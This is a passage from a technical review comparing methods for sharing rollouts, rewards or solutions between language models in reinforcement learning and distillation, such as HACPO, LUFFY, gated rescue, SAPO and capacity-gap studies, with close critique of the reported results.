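| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | 57.9 | 57.5 | 53.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.7 | 46.5 | 42.5 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.1 | 33.4 | 29.4 | 37.2–39.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8 | 23.6 | 17.1 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 21.8 | 23.6 | 20.7 | 22.1–22.8 |

Qwen3-4B gained the most, ending 6.4 points above its score from training alone with double rollouts, though only 3.8 above plain GRPO. The next three weaker models in the table beat their best solo scores by between two and four points.

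Llama-3.2-1B trained with HACPO did not beat the same model trained alone with double rollouts, whichever partner it had. In the pair with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the averages were 22.8% for HACPO and 23.6% for double rollouts. An earlier version of the paper misprinted the second figure as 22.7%, which made HACPO appear slightly better. I would not make much of either loss, because both depend on one benchmark, AIME 2025, which has 30 problems. The solo model scored 7% on it, and the HACPO models scored 2% to 3%.

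Without that benchmark, HACPO is slightly ahead with the Llama partner and slightly behind with the Qwen partner.

The same caution applies to the gains. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so Qwen3-4B's rise there from 77.5% under GRPO to 85% amounts to three problems, yet AMC23 counts as much in the average as the thousands of problems in MATH. On MATH itself, the first three models in the table beat their best solo scores by 1.6, 0.9 and 2.2 points. Zhang and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ and the clipping limits separately for each pair, which may have favored HACPO a little. Their headline average gain of 3.6% over double rollouts matches the average for the six models in the three pairs of their main table. Over all twelve models in the six pairs, the average gain is between 2.6 and 2.8 points.

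The naive-pooling column is less reliable than the rest. Qwen3-4B-Base has identical scores on all seven benchmarks whether it pooled with Qwen3-8B-Base or with Llama-3.2-3B, and Llama-3.2-3B has identical scores with two different partners. Separate training runs are very unlikely to produce such matches, so some of these rows are probably copies. The finding that uncorrected pooling does harm doesn't depend on these rows, because it also holds in the pairs whose rows are distinct. Liu and colleagues separately found that direct sharing of rollouts is sensitive to differences between the models.

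### Which corrections matter

Zhang and colleagues removed the corrections one at a time. Qwen3-1.7B-Base's score fell from 49.3% to 46.5% without the separate baselines, and to 46.2% without weighting its partner's answers by the capability ratio. Both figures are about what the model reached alone, so on this evidence the weaker model needs both corrections to gain anything from sharing. However, about half of each drop comes from the 30 AIME problems.

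The stronger model in the pair, Qwen3-4B-Base, lost 1.5 points without the separate baselines but only 0.1 points (60.1% to 60.0%) without the weighting. Taking bigger steps when learning from a stronger partner seems to have helped the weaker model more than taking smaller steps when learning from a weaker partner helped the stronger one.

The extra discount had a less consistent effect. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 improved the 1.7B model from 63.0% to 66.4% and its partner from 75.6% to 79.2%, but both did worse at $\alpha = 2$ than at $\alpha = 1$. When Qwen3-4B-Base was paired with Qwen3-8B-Base, no setting changed either model's score by more than 1.4 points. Clipping mattered more in that pair. Without it, training became severely unstable, and a clip that did not tighten gave a worse final result.

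### Does the partner have to be stronger?

In all six pairs, the stronger model also beat its best solo score, by about two to three points. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for example, scored 79.9% alone and 81.8% with a partner that had started 15 points below it. Zhang and colleagues attribute these gains to the weaker model's alternative lines of reasoning and informative errors, which the stronger model rarely produces itself. The 8.4% of problems on which the 1.7B model had the higher success rate fit this account, though chance explains some of them.

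Several models appear in more than one pair, which makes it possible to see how much the partner's ability mattered. It mattered surprisingly little.

| Learner | Partner (untrained score) | Learner's score under HACPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base (44.1) | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-1.7B-Base (33.8) | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B (28.9) | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base (41.2) | 49.3 |
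| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-1B (about 18) | 49.6 |

Qwen3-1.7B-Base did as well when paired with a Llama model that fails most problems as with a larger Qwen model that ends up much stronger than it. If Qwen3-1.7B-Base gained mainly by learning from its partner's better solutions, the larger Qwen model should have helped it more.

One possibility is that any source of different answers would produce the gain. Another is that part of the gain comes from looser clipping rather than from the partner's reasoning. A model training alone on double rollouts had every answer held to GSPO's very narrow clipping range, while HACPO gave the partner's answers a range hundreds of times wider, which allowed larger updates from them. An experiment could separate these explanations by having HACPO treat a second set of the model's own answers as if they came from a partner.

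### Two-way sharing against a fixed teacher

Zhang and colleagues also compared HACPO with one-way distillation into the 1.7B model. In their main comparison, the teacher was Qwen3-4B-Base before any reinforcement learning. It was a poor teacher, averaging 41.2%, which is less than the 1.7B model reaches when trained on its own. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the teacher scored 44.5% and its student scored 61.6%.

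A fairer test is to train the 4B model first and then distill it into the 1.7B model. The 1.7B model then reached 46.0%, compared with 49.3% under HACPO. All the one-way methods tested on this model scored between 40.6% and 46.0%, below the roughly 46.5% it reached on its own. The short training run may partly explain distillation's weak result, since several developers rely on distillation from a trained teacher for their released models. But the result still counts against the idea that HACPO's advantage came only from comparing it with distillation from an untrained teacher.

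### Adding one expert solution to the group

A fixed teacher did much better in LUFFY, an earlier method designed for one-way learning (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*). The learner writes seven answers to a problem, and a DeepSeek-R1 solution from an existing dataset completes the group of eight. Yan and colleagues kept only the teacher's solutions that a verifier had accepted, so the learner never trains on the teacher's mistakes.

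The learner imitates R1's solution more strongly when the group's mean reward is lower. LUFFY subtracts this mean from each answer's reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. If all seven of the learner's answers are wrong, R1's solution has an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong answer has −0.125. If four of the seven are right, the solution's advantage falls to 0.375. If all seven are right, it is zero, and the learner stops copying R1 on that problem.

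Simply mixing in R1's solutions lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on six mathematics benchmarks to 44.4%, from 45.5% when it trained alone. Yan and colleagues trace the problem to the importance ratio. They set R1's probability for every token to 1, which avoids having to run R1 or match its tokenizer, so the ratio equals the learner's own probability for the token. A token to which the learner gives a 1% probability has a weight of 0.01, compared with 0.9 for a token to which it gives 90%. The learner therefore reinforced the parts of the solution it would have written anyway and learned little from the unfamiliar steps. Its answers also lost variety faster than when it trained alone.

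To correct this, they pass the ratio $x$ through the function $f(x) = x/(x + 0.1)$. The weight on a token with probability $x$ becomes

$$x f'(x) = \frac{0.1\,x}{(x+0.1)^2}$$

which is about 0.08 at 1%, 0.25 at 10% and 0.09 at 90%. An unlikely token now counts for nearly as much as one the learner already expected. This raised the average to 47.8%, and removing the clip on the learner's own answers raised it to 50.1%. Neither change helped a model that trained without R1's solutions, so the gain does depend on the teacher.

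LUFFY thus gives unfamiliar material more weight, which makes sense because every solution it uses is correct, so the surprising steps are likely to be worth learning. HACPO gives such material less weight. This is also sensible, since a partner model's answers contain many mistakes, and large updates from improbable wrong answers can destabilize training.

The method also worked for weaker learners. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 38.0%, compared with 30.0% when trained alone, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 13.2%, compared with 9.6%. Yan and colleagues also trained the Llama model on harder problems. Its rewards collapsed to zero when it trained alone but rose steadily with R1's solutions, which made up for its own lack of successes.

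In these comparisons, the model trained alone wrote eight answers per problem and the LUFFY model wrote seven. Those counts leave out the computation needed to produce R1's solutions, which a developer without a ready-made dataset would have to generate. The LUFFY model also picked up much of R1's wording. On 1,000 problems outside the training set, Yan and colleagues compared each model's answers with R1's using BLEU, which scores overlapping phrases from 0 to 100. The model trained alone scored 8.8 and the LUFFY model scored 44.8.

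## Sharing only rewards or only rescued problems

HACPO puts another model's answers into the learner's batch and then has to limit the harm they can do. A developer can also share less. On one training system, Liu and colleagues compared training without sharing to sharing whole rollouts, sharing only rewards, and sharing a single correct solution to a problem that the learner had failed completely.

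### One problem through three channels

Suppose two models each write five answers to a problem, the number Liu and colleagues used. The learner gets all five wrong, and its partner gets two right. If the learner trains alone, every advantage is zero, so it learns nothing from the problem.

If the models share whole rollouts, the group has ten answers and a mean reward of 0.2. Without division by the standard deviation, the two correct answers each get an advantage of 0.8 and the eight wrong ones each get −0.2. The learner trains on all ten, using clipped importance ratios for the partner's five.

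If the models share only rewards, the learner still uses the pooled mean of 0.2 but trains only on its own answers, without access to the partner's solution. Each answer gets an advantage of −0.2, so the learner becomes less likely to repeat it. The effect is weaker in practice because Liu and colleagues mix the pooled advantage into the ordinary one with a factor of 0.2, which would leave about −0.04 here.

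The remaining channel, *success-gated transfer*, keeps the ordinary GRPO update and adds a second loss for problems like this one. The system picks one of the partner's correct solutions, $y^*$, converts it to the learner's tokens, and trains the learner to make it more likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} - \lambda\, g(x)\, \frac{1}{|y^*|} \log \pi(y^* \mid x)$$

The gate $g(x)$ is 1 if all the learner's answers to problem $x$ are wrong and a partner has at least one right answer. Otherwise it is 0. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 in the experiments.

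| Channel | Learner's five wrong answers | Partner's two correct answers | Partner's three wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 0 | Not used | Not used |
| Whole rollouts | −0.2 each | 0.8 each | −0.2 each |
| Rewards only | −0.2 each, before mixing | Not used | Not used |
| Rescued problems | 0 | One copied, with weight 0.1 | Not used |

### What shared rewards can change

A different baseline does not change the expected update from a model's own answers, so sharing rewards can only make the updates more or less noisy. Liu and colleagues work out when it helps. Each problem has a best baseline $b^*$, and the variance of the update grows with the squared distance from it:

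$$\operatorname{Var}(b) = \operatorname{Var}(b^*) + H\,(b - b^*)^2$$

Here $H$ is the average squared length of the gradient $\nabla \log \pi(y)$. The pooled mean therefore reduces noise on a problem if it is closer to $b^*$ than the learner's own mean is.

The best baseline can be far from the learner's own success rate. In the earlier example with one right and one wrong answer, the weaker model succeeds 20% of the time and the stronger one 80%. The weaker model's correct answer has a gradient four times as long as its wrong answer, which puts $b^*$ at 0.8. Replacing the model's own baseline of 0.2 with the pooled baseline of 0.5 therefore lowers the variance of a single-answer update to the correct answer's logit from 0.058 to 0.014. The stronger model's variance falls by the same amount. But if right and wrong answers had gradients of the same length, $b^*$ would be 0.2 and pooling would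 add noise to the weaker model's updates.

In the experiments, reward sharing did little harm and brought modest gains. For most of training, two small Qwen models matched or exceeded the accuracy they reached when trained alone. Adding random noise to the baseline, instead of sharing rewards, made both models worse, so the partner's rewards carried useful information. In three other groups of models, including Qwen3-4B-Base paired with Phi-4-mini, average accuracy stayed close to the level reached by training alone.

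Sharing rewards is also fairly safe because the mean of rewards that are all 0 or 1 lies between 0 and 1, so a correct answer never gets a negative advantage and a wrong one never gets a positive advantage. However, a partner's solutions affect the learner only through their rewards, so a model that never finds the right approach to a problem will not learn it this way.

### The comparison on two Qwen models

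Liu and colleagues ran their main comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which specializes in mathematics, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which they call the weaker of the two. They trained both models for fifteen passes through the MATH dataset.

Whole-rollout sharing did worst. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended at 69% on the MATH test set with importance ratios, and at 58% when the system treated the partner's rollouts as the learner's own. Without the ratios, Qwen3-1.7B-Base peaked near 54% and then fell to 46%. Even with them, sharing whole rollouts gave the pair a lower average accuracy than training alone, and the weaker model had more trouble with it. This fits the variance problem described earlier, although the experiment does not isolate the cause.

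Rescued problems gave the best results. The table shows gains in percentage points over the untrained models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 16.9 | 21.5 |
| With rescued problems | 17.9 | 25.3 |
| Copying the partner's solutions afterwards | 8.8 | 14.6 |

Rescue therefore added 1.0 and 3.8 points to what the models gained alone. Liu and colleagues ran each configuration once, and a one-point difference could easily come from the random seed. The 3.8-point gain is more convincing, but it also comes from one run with one small model.

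The comparison with training alone is also the only very informative one here, because Qwen2.5 models can improve on MATH even without correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a subset of MATH by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes this mainly to test problems in the model's earlier training data. On newly generated calculations, the model improved steadily only with correct rewards. Such contamination would inflate the solo and rescue scores alike, so it casts less doubt on the difference between them.

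The pair is a poor test of what happens when abilities differ widely, because the two models performed about equally well. On a sample of 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 64.8% and the supposedly weaker Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 65.4%. Their strengths differed, though, and each solved about a quarter of the problems that the other failed.

### How much the gate itself contributes

In the last row of the table, the models first trained alone. Liu and colleagues then collected the correct solutions from both runs and fine-tuned each model on the other's. The models finished 8.1 and 6.9 points below training alone. The researchers conclude that it matters to copy only after a failure and to keep reinforcement learning running at the same time. But the copying stage also used a learning rate twenty times higher and trained only a small set of added weights, so the experiment cannot show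 how much of the loss came from removing the gate.

Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *More Than One Teacher*, removed only the gate. The learner writes eight answers, and if all fail, the method replaces two of them with correct solutions from a pool of four teachers with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 40.4% on six mathematics benchmarks with this method and 36.1% when trained alone. Weaker learners also improved. The 1.5-billion-parameter version went from 19.6% to 22.5%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from 16.6% to 24.5%.

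When teacher solutions replaced wrong answers even if the learner had also succeeded, the 7B model again averaged 40.4%, but its answers became almost twice as long and training took 47 hours instead of 32 on the same four GPUs. The gate therefore saved computation and limited how much of the teachers' wordiness this model picked up, but did not make it more accurate. Training the model on its own took only 22 hours, so the gains over that baseline required more computation.

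### Why the gate protects the weaker model

The gate keeps out the partner's mistakes, including the kind that made pooling point the wrong way in the earlier three-answer example.

The gate also reduces the risk that copying one good solution will displace another, because a model that has just failed five times usually has less to lose. Some risk remains, because a model with a 21% success rate, like the one in the earlier example of displacement, still fails five times in a row 31% of the time.

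On every other problem, the learner gets the same update it would get training alone, based on its own rewards and baseline. This matters for the second condition of safety, that the reward should reflect what the model did itself. The copied solution does not count as the learner's success or make the learner's own wrong answers look better or worse.

Little is copied in total. In a batch of 256 MATH problems, the gate opened nine times for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and seven times for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The copied solutions increased the number of tokens the system had to process by 0.65%, whereas sharing whole rollouts required the learners to score as many extra tokens as the models had generated. During training, the models with rescued problems gave answers at least as varied as those of models trained alone. Sharing whole rollouts made the stronger model's answers less varied and moved the weaker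 model further from its starting point.

### Problems the gate cannot rescue

If the learner solves a problem with probability $p$ and its partner with probability $q$, and each writes five answers, the gate opens with probability

$$(1-p)^5\,\big[1-(1-q)^5\big]$$

With a partner that almost always succeeds, this is about 77% when the learner's success rate is 5%, 33% when it is 20%, and 3% when it is 50%. The extra help decreases as the learner improves, which prevents endless imitation but also means that rescue cannot do much for a model whose remaining errors are on problems it usually solves.

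The gate also can't help when both models fail. Both Qwen models failed 61 of the 256 problems in the batch. Qwen3-1.7B-Base failed another seven that its partner solved, so the gate rescued only about 10% of the 68 problems that Qwen3-1.7B-Base failed. A much stronger partner would presumably rescue more, though its solutions might be harder for the weaker model to learn from.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base assigned the tokens of its rescue solutions a geometric mean probability of 0.79. The figure was 0.45 for Qwen3-4B-Base copying from Phi-4-mini, a model from a different family. A lower probability means the copied text is less like what the learner would write itself, so each rescue requires a larger change to the learner.

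In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026) never train the small model on its teacher's words. They put a correct teacher solution and a wrong student solution into the prompt, without saying which is which, and the student writes a new answer. A student with 0.8 billion parameters averaged 50.3% on sixteen benchmarks with images, compared with 45.5% for the best GRPO version. A teacher can therefore help without supplying text to copy, but the main comparisons were with GRPO and distillation, so they do not show whether the method beats a gated loss.

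### When the verifier is wrong

The gate relies entirely on the verifier to judge solutions. If the verifier accepts a bad one, the learner copies all of it, including any faulty reasoning that happened to end in the right answer. Accepted solutions are most likely to be bad on the problems the gate selects. Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers. About one accepted answer in 400 is then wrong on a problem that the partner solves 80% of the time, compared with about half on a problem that it solves 1% of the time.

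The partners in the Qwen experiment were in between. On the nine problems where the gate opened for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its partner had succeeded in 12 of 45 attempts. On the seven problems where it opened for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the partner had succeeded in 18 of 35. A mathematics verifier that compares final answers rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it cannot detect a lucky guess or a solution a malicious partner has tampered with.

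Guessing is a bigger concern with multiple-choice questions. In a group of three Qwen models, the gate opened on 9% of MATH problems but on 31% of questions from HellaSwag, which asks for the best of four endings to a short text. If all three models guessed at random, the gate would open for a given learner on about 22% of such questions. The models were probably not just guessing, but a correct letter is weak evidence that the reasoning before it is worth copying.

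### Better answers or better formatting?

The largest gains were in a pair of models from different families, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Ministral-3B-Instruct. Liu and colleagues trained them for 50 steps on a mixture of MATH and six sets of questions about science and everyday situations. On several of these sets, rescue raised accuracy by 10 to 30 points over training alone.

These numbers depend partly on how the models formatted their answers. The models were told to put the final answer in a box, and the scoring program checked the contents of the box for an exact match with the expected answer. A correct answer outside the box counted as wrong. Several models started with low scores under these rules, so part of what they had to learn may have been where to put the answer.

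Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how large such an effect can be. Lyu tested four 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using multiple-choice questions on other subjects. Lyu scored the answers once with programs copied from public code and again with a program that also recognized answers stated outside the box. The second scoring removed 82% of the apparent gain. Even when the prompt asked for a box, 79% of the gain came from formatting. However, in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by a different recipe, formatting explained almost none of the gain.

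Liu and colleagues note that their solo and rescue runs used the same prompt and scoring. This makes the score comparison fair, but it does not rule out a difference in formatting. A model that reasons correctly but never boxes its answer fails every attempt, so GRPO gives it no signal. The gate then opens, and the partner's solution shows the model the boxed format the verifier requires. Rescue could therefore teach the format much faster than solo training, especially in only 50 steps. Rescoring the saved answers with a program that is more lenient about format would show how much of the gain remains.

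### Swapping rollouts in a crowd

Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, saw a format spread between models in this way. In their method, SAPO, many computers each train their own model and swap rollouts as plain text. In an early version, the researchers rewarded the models for correct formatting, but they dropped that reward because the right format spread through the network almost immediately without it.

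In the controlled experiment, eight copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B trained for 2,000 rounds on puzzles in areas such as arithmetic and logic. In every round, each model trained on eight questions, with eight answers to each. Some of these questions and answers were its own, and the rest came from other models. The table shows the total reward collected by all eight models.

| Own groups | Groups from others | Total reward | Relative to training alone |
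|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 562 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 2 | 854 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 6 | 946 | 1.68 |

An even mix of a model's own answers and those of other models nearly doubled the reward, although each model wrote only half as many answers as it would have alone. When models took six groups of answers from others, their performance swung up and down as they learned things and then forgot them. Amico and colleagues suggest that worse models' answers harmed better models, and that the supply of useful answers shrank when every model took many and contributed few.

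Part of the gain from sharing may come from filtering rather than from learning from other models. Before choosing from the shared pool, the models discarded groups in which every advantage was zero, since these teach a model nothing. Models training alone had to use all their own groups, including those. A fairer comparison would have let the solo models generate extra groups and discard the useless ones too.

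SAPO treats the other models' rollouts as if the learner had written them, much like the uncorrected sharing that did so badly in the Qwen pair. It probably worked anyway because the eight models started out identical and would have written similar answers. For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about models of unequal ability.

Amico and colleagues also ran an open trial, in which thousands of volunteers trained various models on their own computers. After about 175 rounds, Qwen2.5-0.5B did significantly better in the network than alone, while the stronger Qwen3-0.6B did about equally well either way. This would fit with weaker models gaining more from sharing, but volunteers joined and left freely, and the researchers did not control which partners a model learned from. The models also picked shared rollouts at random without discarding the useless ones, and the researchers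 suspect that better selection would have helped the stronger model too.

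## Copying a stronger model's written solutions

Unlike the rescue method in the previous section, ordinary *solution copying* has no gate and no reward. The weaker model, or student, trains on all of a stronger teacher's solutions, usually except those with a wrong final answer. For a problem $x$ and a teacher's solution $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

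The student needs only the teacher's text, so the teacher can be another company's model, available only as a paid service. But during training the student predicts each token from the teacher's preceding tokens $y_{<t}$, never from its own. It also learns to write steps it may not have been able to find itself.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

After training, the student has to continue from text it wrote itself. Suppose it gets 1% of steps wrong when the preceding steps look like the teacher's work. If it recovered from each mistake immediately, it would average one wrong step in a 100-step solution. But a mistake puts it in a situation that rarely occurs in the teacher's solutions, so its training data contains few examples of how to recover. If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the average rises to 37 wrong steps.

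Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the general result for programs that copy an expert. If the program errs at rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's own path, its expected loss over $T$ steps can grow in the worst case as $\epsilon T^2$, compared with $\epsilon T$ for a learner that recovers from its errors. Language models can sometimes notice and repair an error. A teacher that corrects itself in writing gives the student some examples of this, though they show the teacher's mistakes rather than the student's.

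The obvious remedy is to train the student on its own writing. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) notes that a moderate amount of this text can help, but too much can misguide the student because the text is noisy.

### Copying steps without the knowledge behind them

A teacher may quote a theorem or skip three lines of algebra because it has already learned the result. A student that hasn't learned it can still be trained to write the same words. The loss rewards the student for stating the theorem as confidently as the teacher did, and never for expressing doubt. On a new problem, the student may then write something that sounds like a theorem but isn't one.

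The best evidence for this comes from factual questions. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions from memory, including some about facts it didn't already know. The model learned these new facts slowly, and as it did, it gave more wrong answers about things it had known before. The experiment supports the worry about copied reasoning only indirectly, because it tested isolated facts rather than steps in a solution.

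Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found a related problem in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, an early study of models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. More targeted tests showed that the models had hardly closed the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the copied answers covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's style much better than its factual accuracy.

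### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

The strongest teacher may not be the best one if the student can't use everything it writes. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that in reasoning, students with up to about 3 billion parameters often learned more from a smaller teacher, or from shorter solutions, than from the most capable model available. Researchers call this the *capacity gap*.

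Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) made the largest set of comparisons since then in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* They had eleven teachers each write three sets of solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and trained five students on each set separately. Using three sets per teacher reduced the effect of luck. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on four mathematics benchmarks for seven of the teachers, strongest first.

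| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |
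| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 34.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking both scored about six points higher than QwQ-32B, but they were usually worse teachers. Students of Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored five to eight points below students of QwQ-32B in all five cases. DeepSeek-R1's students scored lower in four of the five, though the difference was only 0.3 points for Qwen3-14B. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the eleven teachers' own scores and their students' scores is about 0.34. It drops to roughly zero without Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, which was a weak model and a very poor teacher.

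The teacher's model family explains only part of this. The two GPT-OSS models were poor teachers for every student, and Yang and colleagues suggest that small models have more trouble learning unfamiliar styles of reasoning. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking belongs to the same family as four of the students, and it was a worse teacher than QwQ-32B for all four.

Choosing the most familiar solutions does not work either, because familiar text leaves little to learn. Solutions from Magistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter teacher, were less surprising to Qwen2.5-7B than those from Qwen3-8B, yet the student reached only 47.6% after training on them, compared with 52.0% after training on Qwen3-8B's. Yang and colleagues therefore combine two measurements. A token's *surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives it, and its *rank* is its place in the student's list of likely next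 tokens. Their score for a solution is the average rank divided by the average surprisal, and lower is better. For example, a token with a probability of 10% that ranks second has a ratio of $2/2.3 \approx 0.9$, while a token with a probability of 0.1% that ranks fiftieth has a ratio of $50/6.9 \approx 7.2$. The best-scoring solutions thus contain steps that the student would seldom take but that still rank high among its likely next tokens. Across the five students, this score had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the results of training, in the predicted direction.

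### How far a student can continue a correct solution

A more direct test is to show the student part of a teacher's solution and see whether it can finish. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 correct solutions and revealed the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each. Qwen3 students then wrote four continuations from each point. On average, the 0.6-billion-parameter model reached the right answer in 71.0% of attempts, the 1.7-billion model in 85.5% and the 4-billion model in 91.9%.

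The smallest model had done badly beforehand on half of the solutions. On this half it succeeded 48.0% of the time, while the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 84.8% of the time. On the other half, the smallest model already succeeded 94.0% of the time. The difference between the two halves was 66 points when the smallest model saw a quarter of the solution and 23 points when it saw three quarters, so on the harder half it usually needed to see most of the teacher's solution to succeed.

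The difference between the halves comes partly from how the researchers chose them. They sorted the solutions by the smallest model's own success, which guarantees a wide spread for that model and tends to give a narrower one for any other. A student's failure to finish a solution also doesn't prove that the solution was a bad match, since the problem may be hard. The length of the solution and how readily the untrained student reached the answer together explained 60% of the variation in the student's ability to continue. Adding a measure of how much two training methods differed on the solution raised this only to 65%.

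Those two methods were copying and a variant that uses the same written solutions but trains the student to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token. On a mathematics test, the variant beat copying by 15.8 points after training on solutions the small model could not continue reliably, and by 8.8 points after training on the others. So a correct solution may be useful to a weak student only if it comes with more information than the words. The variant's benefit over no training shrank as students grew. On 581 olympiad problems, the 0.6-billion-parameter model gained 4.3 points and the 1.7-billion model 2.6, while the 4-billion model gained nothing and the 8-billion model lost 1.0. However, the two smaller students updated all their weights, while the two larger ones trained only a small set of added weights, so size may not be the whole reason.

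### What a limited student can represent

In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) had two teacher models solve 12,000 problems. For each problem, they trained one copy of a student model on the solution it assigned the higher probability and another copy on the other solution. After five passes through the data, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 57.6% on 500 MATH problems with the more likely solutions and 44.4% with the less likely ones. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 92.0% and 93.0% respectively, and did better with the less likely solutions on nine of ten benchmarks. That model also comes from a newer generation, so the difference between the two students may be due as much to ability as to size. Each score is the best of twenty checkpoints, which inflates the results of all the runs.

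Some of the small model's failures looked like rote learning. Given a problem about a sequence $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_{2023}$, the 1.5B model trained on unlikely solutions repeated the question and then wrote "2023" over and over. A 3B model got stuck repeating one formula.

To explain such failures, Dang and colleagues analyze a much simpler learner, a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature of an example by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The teacher has weights $w_*$, the student starts at $w_0$, and a low-capacity student can adjust its weights only in certain directions. Their Theorem 6.2 gives the student's weights after long training on the teacher's probabilities as

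$$\hat{w} = w_0 + P\,(w_* - w_0)$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of the difference that the training examples reveal and the student can represent. If the teacher's weights are 1 and 2, and the student starts at zero and can change only its first weight, it ends at 1 and 0. It learns the half it can represent and nothing of the rest, however long it trains.

This can't be true for every dataset, and the exceptions are worse for the student. Suppose the only training example has the features $(1, 1)$. The teacher's total is 3, which gives a probability of 95%, and the student can match it perfectly by raising its one adjustable weight to 3 instead of 1. On a new example with features $(1, -1)$, the teacher's total is −1, or 27%, but the student still gives 95%. The student is confident and wrong because it used the first feature as a substitute for the second, which it can't represent. Language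 models are far more complicated, but the example shows how copying correct answers could teach a limited student to guess.

### The case that the gap matters less in practice

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, accept that the capacity gap exists but doubt that it should often change a developer's choice of teacher. They reran the experiments of Li, Yue and colleagues with the original code and data, using students from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and added the students' scores from before any copying. In most cases, copying had made the student worse, so the original experiments had mostly compared how much different teachers lowered the students' scores.

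They also object to how the original study chose its solutions. It kept only solutions to problems that both teachers had solved, so that any difference would come from the quality of the reasoning. A developer would keep every correct solution, and a stronger teacher produces more of them, especially for hard problems.

Kajitsuka and colleagues tested copying on 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. They chose tasks on which the teachers as a group scored more than 30 points above the students, since copying was likely to help there. Each student was smaller than its teacher and trained on all of that teacher's correct solutions. One experiment compared teachers with 14 and 72 billion parameters. The other compared a 32-billion-parameter teacher that writes short solutions with QwQ-32B-Preview, which writes long ones.

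Copying consistently improved the students on 11 tasks in the experiment with large and small teachers, and on 10 in the experiment with long and short solutions. Kajitsuka and colleagues then checked those tasks for the pattern a capacity gap should produce, in which the weaker teacher is better for the smallest students but loses its advantage as students get larger. They found it on 8 of the 11 tasks in the first experiment, which seems to me a good deal more than I would expect from their conclusion, and on only 2 of the 10 in the second. But most of these results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task, and the pattern did not hold up when they repeated four tasks with three random seeds.

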